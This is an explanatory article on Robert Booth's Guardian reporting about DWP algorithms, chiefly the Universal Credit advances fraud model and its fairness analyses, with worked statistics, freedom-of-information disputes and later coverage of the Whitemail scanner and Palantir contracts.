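# Robert Booth's reporting on algorithms and AI in UK public services and welfare

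## What has Robert Booth reported about algorithms in British public services?

Robert Booth is the UK technology editor of the Guardian. According to The Orwell Foundation, he has also covered housing and homelessness for more than two decades, and much of his work on algorithms concerns people who live on benefits. Since 2019 he has reported on automated systems at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the UK's benefits and the state pension. In the best known of these reports, published in December 2024, he disclosed that the department had found statistical disparities in its own analysis of a computer model used to look for benefit fraud. He has also written about the automation of claims, the secrecy around fraud detection, software that reads claimants' letters and, in 2026, public contracts with the American data company Palantir.

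### Universal Credit, machine learning and the right to ask

Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for working-age people who are on a low income or out of work. Tech Monitor reported that about 5.9 million people claimed it in April 2023. The first payment can take up to six weeks to arrive, so new claimants may ask for an advance, which the DWP recovers in instalments from later payments. Claimants once had to attend a meeting in person to get an advance. The DWP later let them apply online, and fraudsters exploited this. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites audit figures of about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

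One of the department's responses was machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2023) describes how this works for fraud. The DWP gives an algorithm historical claims and fraud referrals, and the algorithm searches for patterns that tend to go with fraud or error. The resulting model scores each new claim. If the score passes a threshold, a member of staff inspects the history and the evidence and decides what to do. Data matching is simpler and involves no learning. A computer compares a claimant's record with one held elsewhere, e.g. by the Land Registry, and flags any mismatch.

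Much of what outsiders know about these tools comes from freedom of information requests. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body should answer a request for information it holds within 20 working days, but may refuse on listed grounds. The DWP most often relies on section 31, which covers information whose release would harm law enforcement. It argues that fraudsters could use the details to get round the checks. It can also refuse when an answer would cost too much to compile. A dissatisfied requester can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner, who regulates information rights.

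For *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025), University of Edinburgh researchers Currie and Spring gathered 51 requests about automated fraud detection that people had sent to the DWP since 2018 through a public website. The department answered seven in full and 24 in part. Some requesters who persisted by complaining to the commissioner obtained documents that the DWP had refused to others.

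Booth has worked from published audits, documents that the DWP released to other people, tender papers and questions put to ministers. These sources are good evidence of what officials planned, tested or wrote down, but weaker evidence of what then happened to claimants, which is the subject of most of the disagreement about his stories.

### The 2019 article on automation and poverty

On 14 October 2019 the Guardian published Booth's "Benefits system automation could plunge claimants deeper into poverty" as part of a series called Automating Poverty. In an accompanying Guardian podcast, Booth explained how and why the DWP was spending more on testing artificial intelligence on benefit claims.

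Global Government Forum's *UK Department for Work and Pensions accelerates use of robots* (2019) repeated the article's main findings for civil servants a week later. The DWP had hired nearly 1,000 IT staff in 18 months. It was spending about £8 million a year on a unit called the Intelligent Automation Garage, where computer scientists were developing more than 100 systems. In one tender document, the department sought help to build systems that could carry out tasks "without human intervention". It had automated 15 processes by February 2019 and planned another 11 that year.

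Most of this was robotic process automation, which is software that performs routine clerical steps in place of a person. But the DWP was also testing artificial intelligence to judge whether people's statements about their childcare and housing costs were likely to be true. Global Government Forum wrote that this software was thought to compare each claim with thousands of earlier ones, but the department had refused freedom of information requests about how it gathered data on citizens.

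The claim about poverty rested instead on comments from claimants and others. Claimants told the Guardian that they feared the new systems would deepen hardship, and some described the existing online service as hostile. Frank Field, who then chaired the House of Commons committee on work and pensions, warned that claimants could be left at the mercy of online systems. Lina Dencik of Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab called for research into which groups the algorithms would be more likely to target. This material did not include a measurement of the new tools' effect, and most of the tools were not yet in use, so the headline was correctly worded with "could".

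The DWP replied that automation improved accuracy, sped up the service and freed staff to help the people who needed it most. It has also maintained that it does not automate benefit decisions. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a study by the law reform charity JUSTICE that cites Booth's article for the £8 million figure, records the department's position that automation replaces rule-based processing steps, while the Secretary of State still decides entitlement. JUSTICE nevertheless found that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors in decisions, though it also saw manual DWP processes that claimants would benefit from having automated.

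### The 2023 reports on fraud detection

The DWP confirmed in its annual accounts in July 2022 that it was using machine learning against Universal Credit fraud. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, believed this was the first confirmation. That same month, the Guardian asked the DWP what information went into the algorithm. The department declined to answer, saying that disclosure would harm the prevention or detection of crime.

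Ministers took the same position in Parliament. In May 2023 an MP asked whether the DWP had assessed the effect on equality of its machine-learning trials on advances. In *Universal Credit*, the minister Tom Pursglove (2023) replied that the department had. But he said he had no plans to publish how the algorithms worked or what the trials had found, because fraudsters could exploit the information. He added that humans always made the decisions about fraud, and that the Information Commissioner's Office broadly supported how the benefits system was using AI.

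A month later, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, published the audit behind Booth's July 2023 report on the wider use of machine learning in Universal Credit. The office disclosed that the DWP was investing some £70 million in advanced analytics, including machine learning, between 2022-23 and 2024-25 and expected to save about £1.6 billion by 2030-31. Besides the model for advances, in use since 2021-22, the department had piloted four more for the main areas of risk: undeclared partners, self-employment, capital and housing. The DWP estimated that it had overpaid £5.5 billion of Universal Credit in 2022-23, or 12.8% of spending on the benefit.

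The auditors saw an inherent risk that such models would pick out vulnerable people or groups with protected characteristics, which are attributes covered by equality law, such as age, disability and race. Before launch, the DWP had tested its tools for effects by age, gender and pregnancy. The results were largely inconclusive, but there was some evidence that some models were biased toward selecting older claimants. The department considered this unsurprising because fraudsters tend to give an age over 25 to get a higher payment. It told the auditors it repeated the analysis every week and had found no further significant disparities.

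That is weak reassurance, because there was a good deal the DWP could not test. Many claimants had skipped the optional questions about their background, and the department kept some of the relevant personal data apart from its fraud platform for security reasons. The auditors accepted that openness might tip off fraudsters, but thought the DWP should still be able to show that it was not treating any group unfairly. They also noted that, even with human review, payment stops until a member of staff has responded to the flag, and that the DWP had yet to show that its choice of cases caused no harmful delay.

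Booth returned to the subject on 3 September 2023 with "UK warned over lack of transparency on use of AI to vet welfare claims". According to Digital Watch's summary of the article, *UK's information commissioner warns DWP of contempt of court*, the commissioner had given the DWP 35 days to improve its handling of information requests or risk contempt of court. The department said it took compliance with the Freedom of Information Act seriously and constantly reviewed its approach to publication.

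The ruling that best fits the story by date and subject is the Information Commissioner's Office's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2023), issued on 18 August. It is milder than the headline suggests, because it did not require the DWP to reveal how the risk model for advances worked. Someone had asked for information about the model. The DWP first refused on law-enforcement grounds, then argued during the investigation that answering would exceed the cost limit. The commissioner accepted this second argument but found that the DWP had not given the requester reasonable help in narrowing the request. The 35 days were for the department to provide that help.

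The threat of contempt was real but routine. A week earlier, the Information Commissioner's Office had used nearly identical wording in a decision telling the DWP to reconsider a request it had not fully answered about impact assessments for its risk and intelligence service. It used the wording again in December 2023, in a dispute unrelated to algorithms, over the policy of moving people on to Universal Credit. Currie and Spring, citing Booth's article, write that the DWP risked contempt for withholding details of its modelling techniques, which goes further than the August decisions do.

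Pressure from the commissioner did lead to some disclosure, though. Two requesters in the Edinburgh collection who had complained about refusals eventually received data protection impact assessments, in which a public body weighs the privacy risks of a new use of personal data. One of these assessments covered the model for advances. Both were heavily redacted, and the last correspondence in each case dates from 15 September 2023, less than a fortnight after Booth's article.

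### The register, the bias finding and the claimants' letters

In November 2024 Booth's reporting turned from the DWP to the whole of central government. Computing's *AI bias uncovered in UK welfare system* describes a Guardian investigation which found that no Whitehall department had complied with the policy requiring them to list their AI systems on a public register. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted this when the newspaper asked him. The lawyer Tom Whittaker quotes him in *How is AI being used in UK government?* as saying that the public had a right to know about algorithms used on its behalf. Kyle's department replied that the requirement was now mandatory and that it would publish a number of records shortly.

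The report on bias followed on 6 December. It was based on a February 2024 fairness analysis that the DWP had released to the Public Law Project. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* quotes the department as responding that the tool did not replace human judgement.

In January 2025 the Guardian ran two further stories about the DWP, both of which *DWP AI* (Dent, 2025) traces to freedom of information requests. One concerned Whitemail, a tool that scans claimants' letters and picks out people who may be vulnerable, so that staff can help them sooner. In an internal assessment, officials had written that the people whose letters it scanned "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". In *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025), the Independent quotes Meagan Levin of the anti-poverty charity Turn2us, who called it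 deeply troubling to process medical and financial details without claimants' knowledge and consent. According to the DWP's documents, it encrypted the data and deleted the originals.

Ten months later the Department for Work and Pensions published its own description, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. The system processes about 25,000 documents a day. Software first converts each letter, including handwritten ones, to machine-readable text and removes personal data. A language model then checks the text for themes such as suicide, domestic abuse and financial hardship. If it finds a match, the letter's reference number goes on a daily list for trained staff, who can retrieve the original and decide whether to intervene. Other letters get a label, e.g. "change of address", and go to the right team. The tool is not used to decide entitlement. Its developers came mainly from the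 consultancy Accenture and worked in the Garage, the unit Booth wrote about in 2019.

This makes Whitemail a different case from the fraud models. A wrong flag takes up some staff time, whereas a missed case may leave a person in crisis waiting in the ordinary queue. The DWP has published little about this risk. It tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, then had staff check the output daily once the tool was running. It reports stable performance but gives no figure for how many vulnerable people the scanner overlooks. The description also doesn't address Levin's complaint about consent.

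Booth also reported in January that the DWP had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes. As recently as November, the department had presented two of them as examples of what the technology could do for staff. Aigent was meant to speed up disability payments by summarising evidence, and A-cubed was meant to give jobcentre advisers quick access to guidance. A government spokesperson said that such trials were deliberately short and that not all of them were meant to last. Dent, who had made her own requests about the same tools, largely agreed. She was encouraged that the department stopped using tools that disappointed, and she learned that some lessons from A-cubed were going into a successor called DWP Ask. But she objected that the public had to extract the information.

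### Palantir and public contracts

By 2026 Booth was also writing about the state's software suppliers. The profile *Robert Booth*, on the site Journalist.net, lists a May 2026 article on London mayor Sadiq Khan's decision to block a £50 million AI deal between the Metropolitan police and Palantir. Another article from that month treats the dispute as a test of how public services should use AI. In June he reported critics' fears that a Palantir deal with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, could expose British financial data to the United States. In July he covered MPs' calls for the Labour government to abandon Palantir's £330 million software contract with the National Health Service.

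## How does the benefit-fraud model work, and what did the December 2024 report reveal?

The model at the centre of Booth's December 2024 story scores requests for Universal Credit advances and does not assess entitlement to the benefit itself.

### Why the DWP wanted a model

The DWP began taking online applications for Universal Credit advances in July 2018, mainly to relieve hardship during the wait for a first payment, but also to save an estimated £21 million a year in staff time. According to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit advances fraud*, published in March 2020, the department said it had known about the risk of fraud but could not produce any evidence that it had considered that risk.

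The National Audit Office described several illegal practices. Some people gave false information to get a larger advance. Others applied with someone else's personal details, with or without that person's consent. Some people also allegedly spread instructions on social media. Suspected cases peaked at over 15,000 in July 2019, and by the end of that year the DWP had identified 97,780.

The estimate of £98 million to £147 million is rough. According to the auditors' explanation, which the DWP quotes in a data protection impact assessment of the model, the department multiplied two round figures for an average advance, £1,000 and £1,500, by 97,780. Investigators had taken an initial look at only about a third of the cases, and on that basis the DWP suspected that nearly all of them were fraudulent. The estimate could also be too low, since the auditors thought there might be almost 50,000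 more suspicious cases, worth up to £74 million. Johnstone (2020), in *DWP hit by up to £221m in fraudulent claims for Universal Credit*, reports that the DWP paid 2.5 million advances over the same period, so the cases it had identified were about 4% of the total.

The DWP first reduced the fraud through interviews. In September 2019 it began to require a face-to-face meeting before it paid an advance, and by December suspected cases had fallen to just over 2,000 a month. The pandemic stopped the meetings, and the department recorded a new spike. It could have asked every claimant for evidence before paying, but considered this inefficient and a burden on honest people. A model would let it check only the riskiest requests. The DWP told one requester in the collection studied by Currie and Spring that the model had gone live in May 2022.

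The department now says the model "contributed to" more than halving the estimated scale of advances fraud. That may be true, but it is hard to know how much the model contributed, because the interviews had cut monthly suspected cases by more than four-fifths before the model existed.

### From request to decision

The fullest official description is the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which the department added to the government's register of algorithms in December 2025. It describes the model as a supervised binary classifier, which means it learned from examples that people had already labelled ("supervised") and sorts requests into two classes, high risk and not ("binary").

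The examples were older Universal Credit claims that a fraud investigator had judged to be advances fraud or not. Each example paired the claim's characteristics, called features, with that judgement.

This means the model learned to predict investigators' decisions, which is not quite the same as predicting fraud. If investigators had looked harder at one group, they would have found more fraud there, and the model would learn to treat that group's claims as riskier. The DWP acknowledges this danger in its impact assessment, saying the historic data may contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes". It says it tested and improved the model to minimise bias, but it has blacked out much of the explanation.

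The model scores requests for advances before any money is paid. The Universal Credit system sends data from the claim to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. The system refers high-risk requests to a DWP employee, who approves or declines them, sometimes after asking the claimant for more evidence.

If the employee refuses an advance, the claimant can appeal or ask for another one. Staff consider the Universal Credit claim itself separately. The system can automatically approve a request that no fraud control flags, so the department's assurance that a human always decides applies to the requests the model refers, not to every advance.

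The department has not disclosed which claim characteristics the model uses. It also withholds the model's architecture, the size of the training data and the scale of its use.

Employees also receive a control sample of randomly chosen requests that the model did not score as high risk. The DWP compares the share of these that employees reject with the share of the model's referrals they reject, to check whether the model does better than random selection. The department puts the model's advantage at about three to one for 2024-25. The sample is also meant to keep employees from assuming that everything in their queue is suspicious. For the same reason, they see no risk score and are not told that the model made the referral. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, described the mixture to MPs as putting "false positives"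 in front of decision makers.

The legal campaign group Foxglove found a similar arrangement when it spent three years investigating a DWP fraud algorithm with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. Caseworkers saw no score and received a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* does not name the system, so the algorithm may not be the Advances model. Foxglove had hoped to bring a legal challenge, but concluded that, as far as it could tell, the algorithm was not causing disabled people to be unfairly targeted.

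That conclusion doesn't apply to advances. Even if an employee judges each case with an open mind, the Advances model still strongly influences who is checked. The DWP's own data protection advisers wrote that its output could delay an advance or lead to a refusal. Such a delay matters because people ask for advances when they cannot wait for their first payment.

### How the fairness analysis came out

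The DWP carried out its fairness analysis, a statistical comparison of how the model treats different groups, in February 2024. It had promised the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee that it would publish this kind of analysis in its next annual accounts. In those accounts, published on 22 July, the DWP mentioned the analysis but left out the results. As the Public Law Project complained, it said only that the results did not present "any immediate concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact on customers".

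Eleven days later, on 2 August, someone sent the DWP a freedom of information request titled "AI Strategy Information", asking for several strategy documents and the fairness assessment. The department withheld most of them, saying it planned to publish them later, but released a partly redacted copy of the assessment, which it had refused to other requesters. The correspondence ended on 2 September. Currie and Spring, who removed requesters' names from their data, identify this request as the basis of the Guardian's story. Computer Weekly reports that the Public Law Project received the assessment. Booth's article followed on 6 December under a headline that began "Revealed: bias found in AI system".

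The 11-page document contradicted the impression the accounts had left. In it, the DWP reported a "statistically significant" referral disparity and outcome disparity for every characteristic it had analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a later fairness assessment, defines a referral disparity as a difference between groups in how often the model marks their requests as high risk, and an outcome disparity as a difference in how often employees then reject the referred requests. Suppose the model refers 20 of every 1,000 requests from one group and 10 of every 1,000 from another. If employees reject half the referrals in each group, the first group is checked more often, but there is no outcome disparity. If they instead reject five from each group, a quarter of the first group's referrals were correct, compared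 with half of the second's. For every 1,000 requests, 15 were then checked unnecessarily in the first group and five in the second.

It therefore matters a great deal which groups each disparity disadvantages, but the DWP had redacted much of this information. Readers could not tell which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly, how it treated different nationalities, or whether disabled people were more or less likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

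In one unredacted passage, the department wrote that it expected a referral disparity for disability and for age, particularly for people aged 25 and over, because these characteristics go with higher Universal Credit payments. Presumably fraudsters claim to have these characteristics to get more money, and the model then refers more of the requests that include them. This explains why referrals might be higher, but not how many of the extra referrals were wrong.

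Officials said the redactions were meant to stop people gaming the system. In July, the Information Commissioner's Office had accepted a similar argument in *Department for Work and Pensions (Central government)* (2024), its decision on a different request for details of the anti-fraud models. But the argument looks weaker in hindsight as a reason to withhold the direction of the disparities, because the DWP itself published this for several of them a year later.

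The analysis did not cover race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, although the DWP had tested its tools for effects by gender before launch. The department said it had no immediate concerns about these groups either, because its safeguards protected all customers.

### "No immediate concerns" or "hurt first, fix later"?

The DWP argued that the disparities did not amount to unfair treatment, because a human always made the decision. It planned to improve its method, repeat the analysis every quarter, and decide each time whether it was still reasonable to run the model. Caroline Selman, a senior research fellow at the Public Law Project, told the Guardian that in most cases the department had not assessed whether its automated processes risked unfairly targeting marginalised groups. She called this a "hurt first, fix later" approach and said the DWP should stop rolling out tools whose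 risks it could not properly understand.

Selman was right about the gaps. The department had not tested several of the Equality Act's nine protected characteristics on a model that had been live for almost two years. The "hurt" is harder to establish, because published accounts of the document give no figure for how many honest claimants the model delayed or staff wrongly refused. But the DWP's reassurance was not evidence of fairness either. Human review can prevent a wrongful refusal, but it can't make the checks fall evenly because it takes place after the model has chosen whom to check.

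Computer Weekly raised a further problem, automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a computer's output. The DWP had not mentioned it in the analysis, and did not answer when the magazine asked whether it had assessed the effect. The blind referrals and the control sample are a sensible response to this problem, because an employee who doesn't know that a model chose the case has less reason to defer to it. How well this works depends partly on how many random cases are in the queue, which the register entry does not give. If there are only a few, employees may still learn to expect fraud in the cases they receive.

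The DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee declines the request. If employees were harsher on one group, they would reject more of its requests, and the model would appear more accurate for that group than it was. Because employees' decisions are both the main safeguard and the standard for judging the model, it is impossible to tell from a disparity in outcomes alone whether the model, the staff or a real difference in fraud caused it.

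On 17 December, after the story appeared, Andrew Western, a DWP minister, refused an MP's request to publish the equality impact assessment that the department had done before introducing the model. He said that publishing it would make the model less effective against fraud. The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that MPs then asked the department to share its latest fairness results with them, "in confidence if necessary".

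### Did the analysis show who was harmed?

Some later coverage named affected groups that the released text does not identify. The Justice Gap's *AI fraud detection system under fire for bias against vulnerable groups* claims that the tool disproportionately targeted single parents, ethnic minorities and disabled people, and flagged single parents nearly twice as often as other groups. The DWP had not analysed race, and it had hidden how disabled people fared. It did test marital status, but nothing Computer Weekly quotes from the document mentions single parents or a doubled rate.

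Lim makes a different mistake in a Big Issue opinion piece, *AI was meant to make the DWP benefits system more efficient*, writing that the system was apparently getting cases wrong by a "statistically significant" amount. Statistical significance means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, not that it is large. With hundreds of thousands of requests, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

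Williamson (2025), in *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*, writes that the tool was more likely to "incorrectly" flag claimants with certain protected characteristics. This is partly supported. An outcome disparity means that employees cleared a larger share of referrals in one group than in another, so wrong referrals were not evenly spread, but the redactions hid which groups had more of them. Williamson also writes that the AI made assumptions about people based on their age, nationality and marital status, and Computing said it targeted people based on such factors. The DWP had not disclosed whether the model used any of these as features. It could produce the same disparities without them if other details of a claim correlate with age or nationality.

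The word "bias" adds to the confusion. In January 2024 Couling told MPs that the systems did have biases, because "you have to [have] bias to catch fraudsters", and that the issue was whether the law allowed them. Any useful fraud model is biased in this sense, since it must treat some claims as riskier than others. Before the February analysis came out, the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* had gone further, saying that one system for advances had "discriminated against" older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. But discrimination is a legal conclusion, and a disparity alone is not enough to establish it.

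The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, which separately obtained internal DWP documents, was more exact about what the department had measured. The group's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* lists disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. It says the DWP used nationality as a stand-in for ethnicity, relationship status for marital status, and reported illness for disability. These stand-ins are imperfect, because two people can claim as a couple without being married, and an illness reported on a claim form may not meet the legal definition of a disability. The DWP made these points itself in July 2025, when it stopped treating all three measures as protected characteristics, although section 9 of the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race.

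## Do the later figures show that the model is unfair?

In July 2025 the DWP promised to retrain the Advances model, after its figures for the previous financial year showed that the model had referred older claimants and non-UK nationals more often than the results of those referrals justified. Trendall understood that an "effectiveness assessment" due in 2026 would explain the changes. On 3 September 2026 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee published the DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, about an assessment of that kind.

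The July 2025 figures describe the model before the promised retraining, so they cannot show whether it has become fairer since. They show that some groups faced far more mistaken checks than others in the year they cover. The evidence is strongest for claimants over 55.

### How the DWP compared groups

The analysis covers the requests for advances that the model scored between 1 April 2024 and 31 March 2025. If someone had made several requests, the DWP included only one, picked at random. For each group, it then calculated the referral rate and the share of referred requests that staff rejected. It counts those referrals as correct.

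The DWP compared groups by dividing each group's rate by the rate in a comparison group. The result, the relative likelihood, is 1 if the two rates are equal and 2 if the first is twice the second. The DWP always used the largest group for comparison: claimants aged 35 to 44, UK nationals, single claimants, and people who had not reported an illness.

The DWP checked each ratio in two ways. It first calculated a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the range did not include 1, the difference was statistically significant. A significant difference can still be tiny, so the DWP also looked at size, and called a disparity "notable" only if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25. The DWP uses the same band in its statistics on benefit sanctions, but it is only a convention. If a group's referrals were 22% more likely to be correct, for example,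 the disparity would not count as notable.

### How many honest people did the model refer?

The DWP left the underlying rates out of its assessment, so readers cannot tell from the ratios alone how many honest claimants the model sent for checking. To use invented rates as an example, suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests in a comparison group, and staff reject 30 of those 100. By the DWP's standard, the other 70 referrals were wrong.

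For non-UK nationals, the relative likelihood of referral was 2.27, so the model would refer 227 of their 10,000 requests. The relative likelihood of a correct referral was 0.97, so staff would reject 29.1% of the 227, or about 66. That leaves 161 wrong referrals, compared with 70 for UK nationals. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for every group. Its figures are illustrative, but the ratios come from the DWP.

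| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood of correct referral | Wrong referrals per 10,000 requests (invented base rates; comparison group = 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16 to 24 | Ages 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 106 |
| Ages 25 to 34 | Ages 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 72 |
| Ages 45 to 54 | Ages 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 100 |
| Ages 55 to 65 | Ages 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 231 |
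| Ages 66 and over | Ages 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 4,584 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 161 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 77 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 31 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

Different base rates would change the counts, but not the main pattern. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 for checking 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of the older group's referrals was correct. An honest request from the older group was therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to be referred, whatever the true base rates. The equivalent figure for non-UK nationals is about 2.3.

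The invented referral rate of 1% is also realistic. The model cannot have referred more than 100% of requests from people aged 66 and over, and it referred them 49.24 times as often as requests from people aged 35 to 44, the comparison group. It therefore referred at most about 2% of the comparison group's requests and at most about 6% of those from people aged 55 to 65, so most claimants under 66 were never referred.

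The startling figure of 49.24 concerns claimants aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data. There were so few because people of that age can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after a move from tax credits, an older benefit. The DWP advises caution because the sample is small. That is reasonable when estimating the exact ratio, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The past claims used to train the model may have included too few people like this for it to distinguish unusual claims from suspicious ones.

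Some of the figures contradict earlier expectations. In its February 2024 analysis, the DWP predicted disparities for disability and for people aged 25 and over. But in 2024-25 the model referred people who reported an illness about a third as often as people who did not, and it referred under-25s more often than people aged 25 to 34. The figures also don't support the press claim that the model flagged single parents at nearly twice the rate of other groups. It referred single claimants about 1.2 times as often as couples, and the DWP did not separate claimants with children from those without.

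### Why the DWP's test is too easy to pass

The DWP judged fairness by comparing two ratios for each group. The first compares how often the model refers the group with how often it refers the comparison group. The second compares the shares of referred claims that staff reject in the two groups. If both ratios are above 1, the DWP takes the extra referrals as a response to extra fraud. If both are below 1, it also counts the result as consistent. If one is above 1 and the other is 1 or below, the department looks further and may retrain the model.

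This makes some sense. Fraudsters invent their circumstances, and if many of them pose as single 22-year-olds, a useful model will refer more requests that fit that description. As the DWP points out, this would not mean that real 22-year-olds are less honest than anyone else.

On this test the DWP found a "good" outcome for couples and for people who reported an illness, and consistent results for claimants under 35. The results for non-UK nationals and for everyone aged 45 or over were inconsistent. The DWP conceded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for the older groups, but still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment.

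The test ignores the size of the ratios, though, and this matters for couples. The model referred them only 17% less often than single claimants, but staff were 76% less likely to reject their claims after a referral. A model that followed fraud closely would presumably have referred far fewer couples. In the worked example, couples have slightly more wrong referrals than single claimants, 77 against 70, but still pass the test. If fewer than about a fifth of the referrals of single claimants were correct, couples would have slightly fewer wrong referrals instead. Claimants aged 16 to 24 also pass, with 50% more wrong referrals than the comparison group.

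A more basic problem is that the share of referrals that staff reject doesn't measure how common fraud is in a group, because it covers only requests that the model has already picked out. The DWP nevertheless treats consistent ratios as a sign that the model refers a group in line with "the prevalence of fraudulent Advance requests" among that group's claims. To find out how common fraud is among couples, the DWP would need to check couples' requests at random. It already sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests, so it could in principle break those results down by group, although some groups might be too small for the results to be informative.

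### Is the model unfair to foreign nationals?

The answer depends on the definition of fairness. The model's referrals were right about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so someone who thinks a referral should be equally strong evidence against anybody could call the model fair. But honest non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to be in the queue, and someone who thinks innocent people should face the same chance of a check would call it unfair.

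In general, a model cannot satisfy both of these people. If fraudulent requests are more common in one group, an imperfect model that is right equally often about both groups will wrongly refer more people from that group. The DWP makes a similar point when it writes that nobody yet knows whether an effective fraud model could always have identical disparities in referrals and outcomes.

People aged 55 to 65 did worse under both definitions of fairness, so the choice of definition doesn't change the result for them. The model referred them more often and was right about them less often. Age is therefore stronger evidence against the model than nationality, although nationality has had more attention.

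In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority closed an inquiry into the nationality question. This official watchdog protects the rights of citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein who lived in the UK before Brexit took full effect. It reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that the DWP had shown it classified information, including during a site visit, which satisfied it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". It decided to take no further action.

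This is useful evidence that the model doesn't mark people down for being foreign. But it doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27, since other details of a claim may correlate with nationality. The IMA also concluded that the citizens it protects were at no increased risk of disadvantage. That may be right, since the DWP's figures group all non-UK nationals together and EU citizens may fare better than the rest. But outsiders can't check, because the evidence is secret.

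### What the DWP could not test

Age is the only protected characteristic that the DWP measured. It can calculate a claimant's age from the date of birth on the claim, but for characteristics such as race, sex or religion it relies on optional questions. It runs an analysis only when at least 70% of people have answered, and too few of the people the model referred had done so. The threshold is sensible, since people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But without the analysis, the DWP does not know whether the model treats ethnic groups equally.

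The findings on illness can't replace the missing findings on disability, because a reported illness may not legally count as a disability. The low referral rate is mildly reassuring, but a group that does well on average may contain people who do badly. The DWP also couldn't test combinations of protected characteristics, and it accepts that a disparity it found for one characteristic may be due to another.

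Trendall quotes evidence in which Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while claiming that this frees it from its legal duty to treat people equally. The first criticism is fair as things stand, but the second goes too far, at least as a reading of the July 2025 assessment, in which the DWP claims to have met its equality duty and does not ask to be excused from it. The DWP responds to the missing data by saying that its safeguards protect all legitimate claimants, whatever their characteristics. But the main safeguard is a decision that staff make after the model has chosen whom to check.

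The DWP still relies on staff decisions to tell right referrals from wrong ones. If staff turned down honest claimants who could not produce the right document in time, and did so more often with recent arrivals to the country, the figure of 0.97 would make the model look more accurate about non-UK nationals than it is. The error could run the other way if staff gave some groups the benefit of the doubt. To find out, the DWP would need a second person to review a sample of the decisions.

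### Do the savings justify the errors?

British equality law can allow a practice that disadvantages one group if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. So whether the model's disparities are acceptable depends partly on how well it works.

The DWP puts the model's advantage over random selection at 2.9 to one. Its benchmark is a mixture of randomly chosen high-risk and low-risk requests, which it combines "in equal proportions". ("Equal proportions" must mean the same percentage of each kind. If half the combined sample were high-risk requests, the model could never look more than twice as good.)

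This is an advantage, but it does not show how often the model's referrals are correct. If staff reject 1% of randomly chosen requests, 2.9% of the model's referrals are correct, and if they reject 10%, 29% are. The DWP paid out about £0.8 billion in advances in 2024-25 and estimates that fraud and error came to no more than £60 million, or 7.5% of that. Staff might reject a different share of random requests, but if they rejected 7.5%, fewer than a quarter of the model's referrals would be correct, so the 30% in the worked example may well be too high.

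The harm to a wrongly referred claimant is usually small. When staff approved a request that the model had marked as high risk, the median delay was one day, the same as for requests held up by other fraud controls. Requests that no control referred were typically paid the same day. A day's delay matters to someone with no money for food, but it is much less serious than losing a benefit. Still, the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes honest people whose requests staff turned down.

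The benefits are small too. Schofield (2025), the DWP's most senior official, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. In that time staff had rejected about 7,000 of the requests it identified, or some 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024-25. If 30% of referrals were correct, the model would have wrongly referred about 16,000 requests to find those 7,000. If 10% were correct, it would have wrongly referred about 63,000.

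Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the low savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. In reply, a DWP spokesperson again pointed to the model's threefold advantage and to human review. The department did not say whether the savings had covered the cost of building and running the model. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Schofield told MPs that government policy was for measures against fraud and error to return £3 for every £1 spent. By that rough standard, the model's direct savings alone would be enough only if it cost less than about £560,000 a year.

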